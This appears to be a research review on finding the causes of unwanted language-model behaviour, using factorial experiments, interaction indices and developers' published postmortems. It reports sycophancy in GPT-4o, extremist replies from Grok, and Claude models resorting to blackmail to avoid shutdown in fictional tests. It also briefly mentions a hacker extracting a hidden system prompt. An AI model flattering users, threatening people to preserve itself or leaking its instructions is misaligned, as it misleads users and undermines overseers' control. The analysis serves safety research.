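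The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which made twelve models, and measured 32 biases in each. They then asked whether models with similar biases shared a pretrained model or a dataset.

Pretraining mattered more than instruction data. Grouping the models by pretrained model scored 0.104 on a measure of how well a grouping fits, where 1 is a perfect fit. Grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028, and random groups scored 0.014. Publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which other people had fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, showed the same pattern. But even 0.104 is a weak fit, which means that much of the variation has some other source.

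These results do not rule out joint causes. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to let prior beliefs influence judgments of logic, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03 before fine-tuning. After each model's original fine-tuning, the scores were −0.32 and 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most OLMo models still scored negative and most T5 models still scored positive. Fine-tuning seems to have brought out the bias, while the pretrained model determined its direction. The analysis compares groupings and does not estimate an interaction for each bias, so it cannot show how common such interactions are.

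The design would also miss some redundant causes. Every model had one of the two pretrainings and one of the two datasets, so if all four taught the same bias, it would appear in all twelve models and the groups would not differ. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the effect of "pretraining" includes more than the effect of the training text. To save computation, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. They did not study sycophancy, which may have a different balance of causes.

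### Stored memories and how the model receives them

Prompts are much easier to vary than training, so most factorial experiments on sycophancy vary the text given to a trained model. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) studied memory systems, which extract short notes from past conversations and insert them into later ones. In its simulated conversations, a user expresses a misconception to an assistant, and a model then answers a related question. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions for which the model gives the correct answer without context but switches to the user's wrong answer once it has the context.

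The researchers varied both the memory system and the way the earlier conversation had gone. These are the percentages for moral questions:

| Earlier conversation | Full chat history | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant supports the user | 15.5 | 43.7 | 43.7 | 24.8 |
| Assistant objects, user is unmoved | 5.3 | 42.1 | 31.0 | 15.7 |
| Assistant objects, user accepts | 0.9 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

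The assistant's objection reduced sycophancy by 10.2 points when the model saw the full chat history, but by only 1.6 points with Mem0. Bensal and colleagues think Mem0 stores what the user believes and discards the assistant's correction. When they made Mem0 also process the assistant's messages, the sycophancy rate with an ordinary helpful assistant fell from 41.0% to 20.3%. A researcher who tested objections only with Mem0 might have concluded that they have little effect.

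Whether the objection had a larger effect with MemOS or with the full history depends on the scale. It lowered the rate by 12.7 percentage points with MemOS, more than with the full history. In log-odds, however, its effect was smaller with MemOS (about 0.55) than with the full history (about 1.19).

In another experiment, the researchers separated the stored notes from the prompt that presents them. They gave the model either notes or the original chat, with either a minimal prompt or the one that normally introduces memories:

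| Moral questions, % sycophantic | Minimal prompt | Memory prompt | Effect of memory prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat | 12.6 | 21.4 | +8.8 |
| Extracted notes | 27.7 | 31.2 | +3.5 |

The notes and the memory prompt each increased sycophancy, but their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction is −5.3 points, or −0.47 in log-odds, so the two causes look partly redundant on both scales. This evidence is tentative because repeated measurements elsewhere in the study often varied by one to three points, and an interaction combines the errors of four rates.

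### When two passages describe the same user

Passages in a prompt can be redundant too. A user's profile and the earlier conversation may both reveal that the user dislikes being contradicted.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran an experiment close to this case. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each containing a claim that the model should not simply endorse. Before the message came a one-paragraph profile of the user, a long conversation, both or neither. Some of the conversations were with the user described in the profile, and others contained only unrelated math, science and coding questions. The table gives the change in the rate of inappropriate agreement, in percentage points, compared with the message alone:

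| | No conversation | Unrelated technical conversation | Same user's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0 | −1.5 | +1.7 |
| Profile | +7.0 | +2.4 | +3.5 |
| Effect of the profile | 7.0 | 3.9 | 1.8 |

The profile's effect fell by almost three quarters when the model had also seen the user's conversation. But even the technical conversation, which contained nothing about the user, reduced the effect by 3.1 points. The profile's influence may have weakened just because the conversation put 32,000 tokens between it and the final message. A conversation with a very different user reduced the effect to 2.8 points, so only the last point of the reduction, from 2.8 to 1.8, depended on the conversation being with the same user.

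Adding the conversation to the profile lowered the increase in agreement from 7.0 to 3.5 points. Redundancy alone would not have lowered it, so the conversation must also have weakened the profile's influence in some other way.

The reduction in the profile's effect is clear in percentage points but less certain in log-odds. In a log-odds model, the profile alone multiplied the odds of inappropriate agreement by 1.58, and the estimates imply a multiplier of about 1.18 after the same user's conversation. However, the researchers split the reduction into one term for any long conversation and another for the share of it that came from the same user, and neither term was statistically distinguishable from zero. A ceiling effect probably doesn't explain the reduction in percentage points, because the conversation alone raised the rate by only 1.7 points.

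The average also hides differences between models. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. Some models responded more to the profile and others more to the conversation, so two models can have the same rate of inappropriate agreement for different reasons.

### System prompts and user wording

*FIGS* (2026) tests eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, under each of two system prompts, a baseline and one that tells the model to prioritize accuracy. The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight models, a more consistent result than *SWAY* reported for instructions against sycophancy. But it also made seven of them fail more often to validate users when validation was warranted, which a test of sycophancy alone would have missed.

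User wording often combines several features that researchers need to separate. In the benchmark SycEval, a user either objects after the model has answered or states a wrong answer in advance. Only the advance statement names an answer, so either the timing or the naming could cause a difference between the two. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) adds a version in which the later objection also names an answer. It then removes the exclamation marks, the word "CONCISE", or both from this objection. Together with the full version, these form a two-by-two design, which can show whether either feature matters only when the other is present.

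Huang and colleagues tested eight wordings, but none combines cues such as confidence and emotional pressure. The results can therefore show the effect of adding each cue to the neutral prompt, but not what happens when a user is both confident and upset, as real users sometimes are.

### A test of four causes

The same approach could be used to test pretraining text, preference data, the reward model and the system prompt together. These four factors have 16 combinations, but the experiment needs only eight trained models, because each can run both with and without the line in the system prompt. It could proceed as follows:

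1. Pretrain two models, one with the suspected text and one with neutral text in its place.
2. Fine-tune both on the same SFT data.
3. Prepare two sets of preference judgments, one that favors agreement and one that does not. Use each to train two reward models, one with a suspected fault, such as overvaluing compliments, and one with that fault corrected.
4. Train a copy of each SFT model against each of the four reward models, which makes eight models.
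5. Test every model with and without a line such as "be warm and encouraging".

The 16 results are enough to estimate the separate effect of each factor, the six interactions between pairs, and the interactions among three or four factors. They would also reveal causes that fail both removal and addition tests. For example, if the pretraining text and the preference data produce sycophancy only together, while the line in the system prompt produces it alone, the pretraining text will make a difference when the preference data is present and the system prompt line is absent.

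If the SFT data produce enough agreement by themselves, all 16 agreement rates will be high and the four factors will seem irrelevant. Researchers should therefore choose SFT data that leave the model with a low rate of agreement, or vary the data as a fifth factor.

The reward model is also hard to separate from the preference data because the two lie on one causal path. If the correction removed all reward for agreement, the data and the reward model would look like joint causes. The correction should therefore remove only the reward for agreement that did not come from the data.

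Repeated training takes a lot of compute. Pretraining alone would take about 120,000 GPU-hours for three pairs of models of the size that Tice and colleagues used. Repeating only steps 3 and 4 would show how much preference training varies by chance, but the estimated effect of the pretraining text would still rest on one pair of pretrained models. Measuring the effect of the system prompt precisely takes much less compute, because researchers can compare each model with itself.

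### Why testing half of the combinations is not enough

Experimenters often save money by testing only some of the possible combinations of factor settings. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes a chemical experiment that varied acid concentration, catalyst concentration, temperature and monomer concentration in eight runs instead of 16. The design can separate the effect of each factor from the interactions between pairs of factors, but it can't separate all of those interactions from one another.

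To see why, code each factor as +1 when present and −1 when absent. The standard half consists of the eight combinations in which the four codes multiply to +1, namely none of the factors, all four, and each of the six pairs. In every one of these, the product of any two codes equals the product of the other two. The data therefore give only the sum of two interactions:

| Interaction between | Mixed with the interaction between |
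|---|---|
| Pretraining text and preference data | Reward model and system prompt |
| Pretraining text and reward model | Preference data and system prompt |
| Pretraining text and system prompt | Preference data and reward model |

Suppose the preference data and the reward model are partly redundant, with an interaction of −40 points, while the pretraining text and the system prompt work partly as joint causes, with an interaction of +40 points. The half-size experiment would give an estimate of zero for both interactions. Its eight combinations also omit every case with exactly one or three factors, so it never tests adding one factor when none are present or removing one when all four are.

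For the four causes here, the standard half would not save any training. It tests each of the eight trained models with one setting of the system prompt, so it skips only eight tests that need no further training. Researchers could instead train four of the eight models and test each with both prompts. But then they could not separate the effect of the pretraining text from the interaction between the preference data and the reward model, and redundancy between those two could hide an effect of the pretraining text or look like one.

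An experiment that skips some combinations of causes relies on assumptions about them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested such assumptions by fitting their statistical model to seven of their 13 conditions and predicting the results of the other six. The typical error was 1.99 points, only slightly better than the 2.17 points from copying the result of the most similar of the seven.

### Searching through larger sets

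A prompt may contain hundreds of sentences, too many for a full factorial experiment. The simplest alternative is a greedy search, which tries changing each factor separately, keeps the change that helps most, and repeats with the remaining factors. With ten factors, this takes at most 55 tests after the initial one.

A greedy search that removes factors one at a time can stop too early. If two sentences are redundant, removing either one alone has no effect, so a search that continues only while the behavior weakens will leave both out of its explanation. A search that adds factors will find one of the two sentences but leave out the other, which adds no further effect. This kind of search can also miss joint causes, because neither factor has an effect when added alone.

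Shapley interaction indices extend the Shapley value to groups. For a pair of factors i and j, the index is

I(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ],

where v(S) is again the outcome with only the factors in S present, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out both i and j. The second bracket is the ordinary interaction between the two factors when those in S are also present. The index averages it over these sets.

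For the two redundant factors in the first table, the index is −60. If a third factor is equally sufficient, the interaction between any two is −60 when the third is absent and 0 when it is present, so the index averages to −30. With n redundant factors it is −60/(n − 1), which is −6 for a group of eleven. Researchers who set a threshold for the size of the index are therefore more likely to miss pairs from larger groups.

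Averaging can also hide an interaction completely. In the earlier example, the model agrees if any two of three factors are present. Each pair acts as joint causes when the third factor is absent and as redundant causes when it is present, so the average interaction is zero for every pair. The three factors also have equal Shapley values, and together these results make them look additive. The index for all three together would reveal the interaction, but computing indices for larger groups soon becomes impractical. A text with 1,000 features has about 166 million groups of three. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods for calculating such indices could handle only about 20 features.

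### SPEX and ProxySPEX

SPEX avoids listing all the groups by assuming that only a few of them matter. It hides many different sets of words, sentences or other features from a model and records how the output changes. It then fits the formula

f(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|,

where S is the set of features left visible, T is a group of features, and F(T) is the weight of that group. Kang and colleagues choose the hidden sets with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, so that they can work out which groups have large weights. Once they have the weights, they can calculate the Shapley value and the interaction indices from them.

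SPEX worked with about 1,000 features. On movie reviews and two sets of reading questions, it reproduced models' outputs up to 20% more accurately than methods that score features one at a time. In one question with 128 sentences of context, the most important group of three sentences was the one people had marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX can also detect redundancy. When a model described a photograph of a dog with a basketball, different parts of the dog had negative interactions, meaning they contributed less together than the sum of their separate effects.

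With 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a group of features has a large weight, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Decision trees learn such patterns well, so the team trained them to predict the model's output and calculated the weights from the trees. ProxySPEX reproduced the model's outputs about 15–25% more accurately than a method that ignores interactions.

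Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama 3.1 and to the training images of a small classifier. Among the training images, they found both near-duplicates and images that mattered only in combination. Applying ProxySPEX to a language model's training data would take far more computation.

Both methods can miss large redundant groups. If each feature is hidden half of the time, all k members of a group are hidden in only one test out of 2ᵏ, and only those tests show that the group matters. For 100 features, the expected number of such tests is roughly:

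| Size of redundant group | SPEX, 20,000 tests | ProxySPEX, 2,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 5 | 625 | 63 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 15 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

The published accuracy figures would not reveal this problem, because they come from the same kind of random tests, which rarely hide a whole group. A large group also violates the assumption behind SPEX, because its effect is spread in tiny amounts over all of its subgroups instead of being concentrated in a few. ProxySPEX has an additional weakness when a large group matters but its subgroups do not. The three-factor example has this form, since its formula includes weights for single factors and for all three together, but none for pairs.

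The choice of output matters here too. Butler and colleagues measured a logit for movie reviews, but for attention heads they measured accuracy, which has a ceiling that can make heads with additive effects look redundant. To study a sycophantic reply with either method, researchers could treat each sentence of the system prompt, profile and user message as a feature and record the log-odds of agreement. This would be a new kind of problem for the methods, and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that even SPEX's existing tests cover only a handful of datasets.

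Hiding more of the prompt in each test would make redundant groups easier to find. If each sentence is hidden 90% of the time, all ten members of a group are hidden in about 35% of the tests. But two joint causes would both be visible in only 1% of the tests. Researchers looking for both kinds of group therefore need to vary how much they hide.

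## What developers' own investigations of unwanted behavior have shown

Developers usually have to stop a product's unwanted behavior before they find out what caused it. The quickest fix is often to undo several changes at once, and few developers later train the extra models needed for a factorial experiment. But OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have published explanations of six such cases from 2025 and 2026. These explanations are the main evidence about the causes, because outsiders cannot see the training data, the reward signals or most of the test results.

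### Undoing a whole update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Days later, OpenAI gave a longer account, saying that the GPT‑4o update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that these changes had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

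Suppose, for example, that the reward is the average of several signals. The primary signal scores correcting the user 3 points higher than agreeing, and three new signals each score agreeing 2 points higher than correcting.

| New signals added | Average advantage of agreeing |
|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 |
| 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | +0.3 |
| 3 | +0.75 |

Training still discourages agreement when only one of the three new signals is added, so testing each signal separately reveals no problem. Once all three are in place, the reward favors agreement even after any one of them is removed, as in the three-factor example.

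OpenAI's evidence fits other causal structures equally well. The company tested the changes separately but had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, so a change could have "looked beneficial" while making the model more sycophantic. The user ratings signal is an obvious candidate for such a change, since users who like agreeable replies would also have liked its effects. The small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

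Rolling back an update removes all of its changes at once. If the earlier version is less sycophantic, something in the update caused the increase, but the rollback cannot show whether it was one change or a combination. Three changes can be combined in eight ways, counting the case with none of them, and a rollback compares only the version with all three to the version with none. It also doesn't explain any sycophancy in the earlier version.

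The system prompt may have been another cause. Willison (2025), a programmer, quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its hidden prompt. The version Willison published included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". Interconnects, an AI newsletter, points out that OpenAI had changed both the model and the system prompt.

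Both of OpenAI's accounts mention the system prompt as part of the repair, but neither lists it among the causes. Changing the prompt could have helped by removing a harmful instruction or by adding one that counteracted the model's training. Neither account reports testing the previous model with the launch prompt. If that model had become just as sycophantic, the test would have shown that the prompt was sufficient to cause the behavior.

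### Testing a prompt line by line

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted extremist replies on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed an update to code outside the model, which had added outdated instructions to the prompt. The update was live for 16 hours.

xAI said that it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" on the instructions and found three lines responsible, which Willison (2025) reproduces. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

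xAI gave no rates in its statement and did not explain whether it removed the lines one at a time or together, so outsiders can't tell whether the lines were joint, additive or redundant causes. The lines about tone and engagement could well have been redundant, since both encourage Grok to go along with the thread.

According to xAI, the lines in Grok's instructions caused it to reinforce leanings that users had already introduced, including hate speech in the same thread. The instructions and the hateful posts look like joint causes of Grok's replies in those threads.

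xAI also described the fault as independent of the underlying language model. If only the instructions changed that night, the model cannot explain why the replies changed. But the model's training may still have been necessary, because a model with different training might have refused to write such replies under the same instructions. The Decoder, a news site about AI, notes that xAI has disclosed little about Grok's training data or alignment methods. Outsiders could give the three lines to other companies' models, but they can't test them on a Grok with different training.

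A week later, xAI changed the system prompt of a newer model, Grok 4, to fix a different problem. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the model, when asked what it thought, inferred that it should agree with xAI or the company's owner, Elon Musk, and searched for Musk's posts. xAI traced the problem to the model's inference but fixed it by changing the prompt, so the success of a prompt change is weak evidence that the prompt was the cause.

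Anthropic reported a more informative prompt test in April 2026, after users complained about Claude Code, its programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line in the system prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless the task required more. Anthropic had found no harm from this line in several weeks of internal testing. When it investigated, it removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect on a broader set of evaluations. The length limits had lowered performance on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

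Testing many lines on many evaluations will produce some differences by chance, although a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic also says that the line did harm "in combination with other prompt changes". Its removal test cannot establish this, because removing the line from the full prompt would improve performance whether the line was harmful alone or only alongside the other changes. Anthropic would have to add the line to the older prompt and run the same evaluation to find out.

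### Faults that hide or amplify other faults

The length limits were one of three changes behind the complaints about Claude Code:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 |

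From March 26 to April 7, complaints might have continued if only one of the two existing problems had been fixed. The length limits took effect six days after Anthropic fixed the bug, so someone who looked only at the number of complaints could have concluded that the earlier repairs had failed.

Each change affected a different part of the traffic, so a user might have encountered only one of them, and the problems mostly did not overdetermine individual replies. But any one of the problems could produce the general complaint that Claude had become worse, so they were partly redundant as causes of that complaint.

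Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. One changed how messages were queued on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the product displayed the model's reasoning. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing versions meant for the public. Adding a suspected cause and seeing no effect does not rule out that cause if something in the test setup blocks the effect.

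Anthropic had already dealt with a masked fault in 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces one source of degraded replies to the way its software chose tokens on Google's TPU chips:

1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. They added a workaround.
2. On August 26, 2025, they released new code that they believed fixed the root cause, and removed the workaround.
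3. This exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The workaround had been hiding it.

The deeper bug and the removal of the workaround jointly caused the failures that began in August. If engineers had fixed the bug while the workaround was in place, they would have seen no improvement, even though the later failures could not have happened without the bug. A search for recent changes would have found the new code but not the older bug that made it harmful.

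Another fault sent some short requests to servers configured for very long ones. At first, it affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, Anthropic changed how it distributed requests among its servers, which raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, two days later. The change would have been harmless without the fault. Undoing the change would have removed most of the errors but left the fault in place.

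Anthropic confirmed that the token-selection bug affected Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the new code on that model anyway, as a precaution. The rollback provides little evidence about whether the bug affected Sonnet 4, because any improvement could have come from other repairs. In early September, Anthropic also fixed two other faults that had affected the model, the routing fault and one that inserted stray characters.

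### A habit that outlasted its first cause

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures unusually often, mainly in metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, and its use of "gremlin" rose 52%. The company and its users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI found that ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins was concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. This alone does not identify the cause, because the Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language and OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward for the Nerdy style. Either could have encouraged the habit.

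OpenAI then compared replies that its models had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some of which mentioned goblins or gremlins and some of which did not. The Nerdy reward tended to score the creature replies higher in 76.2% of the datasets. That figure does not show how much higher the scores were, and the creature replies may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI could test whether the creature words themselves raised the scores by replacing them in otherwise identical replies and scoring those replies again.

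OpenAI also tracked the habit during training. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. A habit can spread in this way because real training changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt, whereas in the ideal formula for RLHF, a reward for replies to one prompt has no effect on replies to another. For a rare word, equal proportional increases mean nearly equal increases in log-odds, as one would expect if training had strengthened a single shared tendency.

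But another reward that favored creatures in every conversation could produce the same pattern. The most direct test would be to train a model without the Nerdy reward, and OpenAI does not report doing this.

The account goes on to describe a feedback loop:

1. The reward favors playful replies, some of which mention creatures.
2. The model mentions creatures more often.
3. OpenAI uses some of the model's replies as SFT data.
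4. Training on those data strengthens the habit.

A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This tested the effect of removing the personality as a product feature. Users could no longer choose the prompt under which most goblins appeared, but the model's parameters and training data did not change. GPT-5.5 never launched with Nerdy, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* offers some outside support for the trend by quoting Arena, a site where people compare models. Arena saw the rise in its own traffic, where the models had no instruction against creatures.

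GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the habit of using creature words. Its SFT data included many of these words, which may have been enough to pass on the habit. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it may still have been trained with that personality's reward. If it was, and if the data and the reward were each enough to produce the habit, then the habit was overdetermined. OpenAI's account does not separate the effects of the two.

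Once a habit has spread into the training data, removing the reward has a different effect from never having used it. Suppose that after developers remove the reward, each new model inherits 80% of its predecessor's rate of creature mentions through reused replies, and nothing else affects the rate. The next three models would have 80%, 64% and 51% of the original rate. A researcher who looked only at the first of these models would attribute just a fifth of the habit to the reward, although none of it would exist if the reward had never been used.

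OpenAI removed the reward that favored creatures from later training and filtered creature words out of the data. If the habit disappears in future models, this will not show how much each change contributed. In Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI also instructed GPT-5.5 not to talk about goblins or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). OpenAI published a command that removes this instruction, so users can test its effect, but they cannot test the reward or the data in the same way.

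### Inferring a cause from a successful remedy

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models faced fictional ethical dilemmas at work. In one, a model with access to a company's email learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of tests.

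*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's longer account, considers three explanations for Claude's blackmail. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless could have encouraged it by mistake. Training for other skills could have had this side effect. Or the safety training could have had gaps, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers think the gaps were largely responsible. In a post on X quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company said the behavior originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil, and that post-training "wasn't making it worse" but wasn't making it better either.

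Some evidence points to pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on general chat transcripts. With no intervention to prevent it, the model chose blackmail about 65% of the time, so the behavior did not require a full course of post-training. However, the transcripts came from Anthropic's production training and might have passed on traits of the models that wrote them. The result also does not show which pretraining text was responsible. Stories about evil AI are one candidate, but ordinary fiction and news reports also contain many human blackmailers.

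In another experiment, Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training, mainly with alignment data, on a smaller model. The rate of misaligned behavior fell slightly and then leveled off, which is evidence against the idea that the alignment rewards encouraged blackmail. The experiment is a weak test of whether training for other skills encouraged it, because a run focused on alignment data would largely leave that training out.

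Kutasov and colleagues also changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Sonnet 4 misbehaved less often when it was named Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. They infer that the model behaves worse when it is detached from the Claude character. But if safety training gave that character its better behavior, post-training had improved the model in at least one respect.

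The remedies were tested much more thoroughly than the causes. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The first three rows are averages over three scenarios for Sonnet 4. The last row is the blackmail rate in the experiments with a pretrained model, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

| Added training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of an AI refusing similar temptations | 22 | 15 |
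| Similar examples that also reason about ethics | 22 | 3 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 22 | about 1 |
| Documents about Claude's principles, and stories about well-behaved AI | 65 | 19 |

Stories about good AI reduced the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is consistent with stories about evil AI having taught the model to blackmail people, but the good stories could also have helped if the behavior had another cause. In log-odds, the rate fell by about 2.07, from 0.62 to −1.45. Pretraining might have contributed the whole initial 0.62, or it might have contributed −1.38 and a badly designed reward 2.00, which add up to the same number. Subtracting 2.07 gives the same result in both cases, so the remedy's success doesn't show which one is true.

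The advice data give even less specific support for the diagnosis. In those examples, the assistant discusses a user's ethical problem, and there is no threatened AI or science fiction. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the replies to fit its principles, the rate of misaligned choices was 19% instead of about 1%. This shows that the rewriting was the most important step in preparing the data, but it doesn't show where the blackmail came from.

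The remedies support the claim that gaps in Claude's original training contributed to the behavior. The advice data and the ethical reasoning examples each nearly eliminated it, so it would probably have been rare if the original training had included either. The two omissions were therefore joint causes.

It is less clear what the gap consisted of, but a lack of ethical reasoning in the data may have mattered more than a lack of tools. Anthropic emphasizes that Claude 4's safety training was mostly ordinary chat, without the software tools that the model could use in the blackmail scenario. But when the researchers added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts to existing safety training, the improvement was significant but small. The advice data were the most effective remedy, even though they were also ordinary chat.

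To test the claim about internet text directly, Anthropic would have to pretrain a model without the suspected stories and then give it the same post-training. Tice and colleagues ran a similar test on much smaller models and found that filtering out text about AI made misaligned choices less common. This makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible, but the test measured the models' answers to questions about what they would do, and nobody has reported the same test on Claude. A cheaper experiment would compare stories about kind AI with equally good stories about kind people. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know exactly which features of their stories are necessary.

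Eliminating blackmail in the test does not show that its cause is gone. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed after training on scenarios like those in the test. But in situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used broader remedies.

### Which causes the tests could separate

The six cases differ in how directly the developers tested the causes they named:

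| Case | Main evidence for the named cause | Main alternative left open |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Timing, and a rollback of the whole update | The launch prompt or the ratings signal was enough alone |
| Grok's extremist replies | Timing, and removal of prompt lines | The lines were harmful only because of the model's training |
| Degraded Claude replies, 2025 | Separate repairs, and one bug reproduced in isolation | Sonnet 4 may not have had the token-selection bug |
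| Claude Code, 2026 | Timing, separate repairs and removal of prompt lines | The length limits were harmful without the other prompt changes |
| Creature words | A reward audit, and parallel increases during training | Another reward raised mentions everywhere |
| Blackmail | Partial training runs and successful remedies | Training for other skills, or pretraining text unrelated to AI |

Timing is most useful for finding a cause when developers change one thing and the behavior starts immediately. It was least useful for the faults in Claude, where several problems overlapped and old bugs became harmful only after a later change. It is also little help in identifying causes that were already present, such as Grok's training or whatever sycophancy GPT-4o had before the update.

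Ordinary software faults were easier to isolate than training causes. For the token-selection bug, Anthropic's engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the error on TPU chips and gave correct results on ordinary processors. This was close to a clean addition test and required no retraining. There is no equally easy way to isolate a reward signal or a body of pretraining text.

Some of the missing tests would have been easy to run because they needed no training. OpenAI could have run the older GPT-4o with the launch prompt, and xAI could have published the rate of extremist replies for each of the eight combinations of its three lines. Separating the effect of the Nerdy reward from that of the reused data would require at least some retraining, and separating the sources of Claude's blackmail could require new pretraining runs.

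Outsiders can check only some of developers' findings. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed evidence on repetitive language and sycophancy up to October 1, 2026, and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. Trends can also be hard to measure because developers sometimes replace a model without changing its name. On September 25, for example, Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro service with a version meant to repeat itself less. A researcher who didn't know this and compared replies from before and after that date might attribute the difference to the prompts or to chance.
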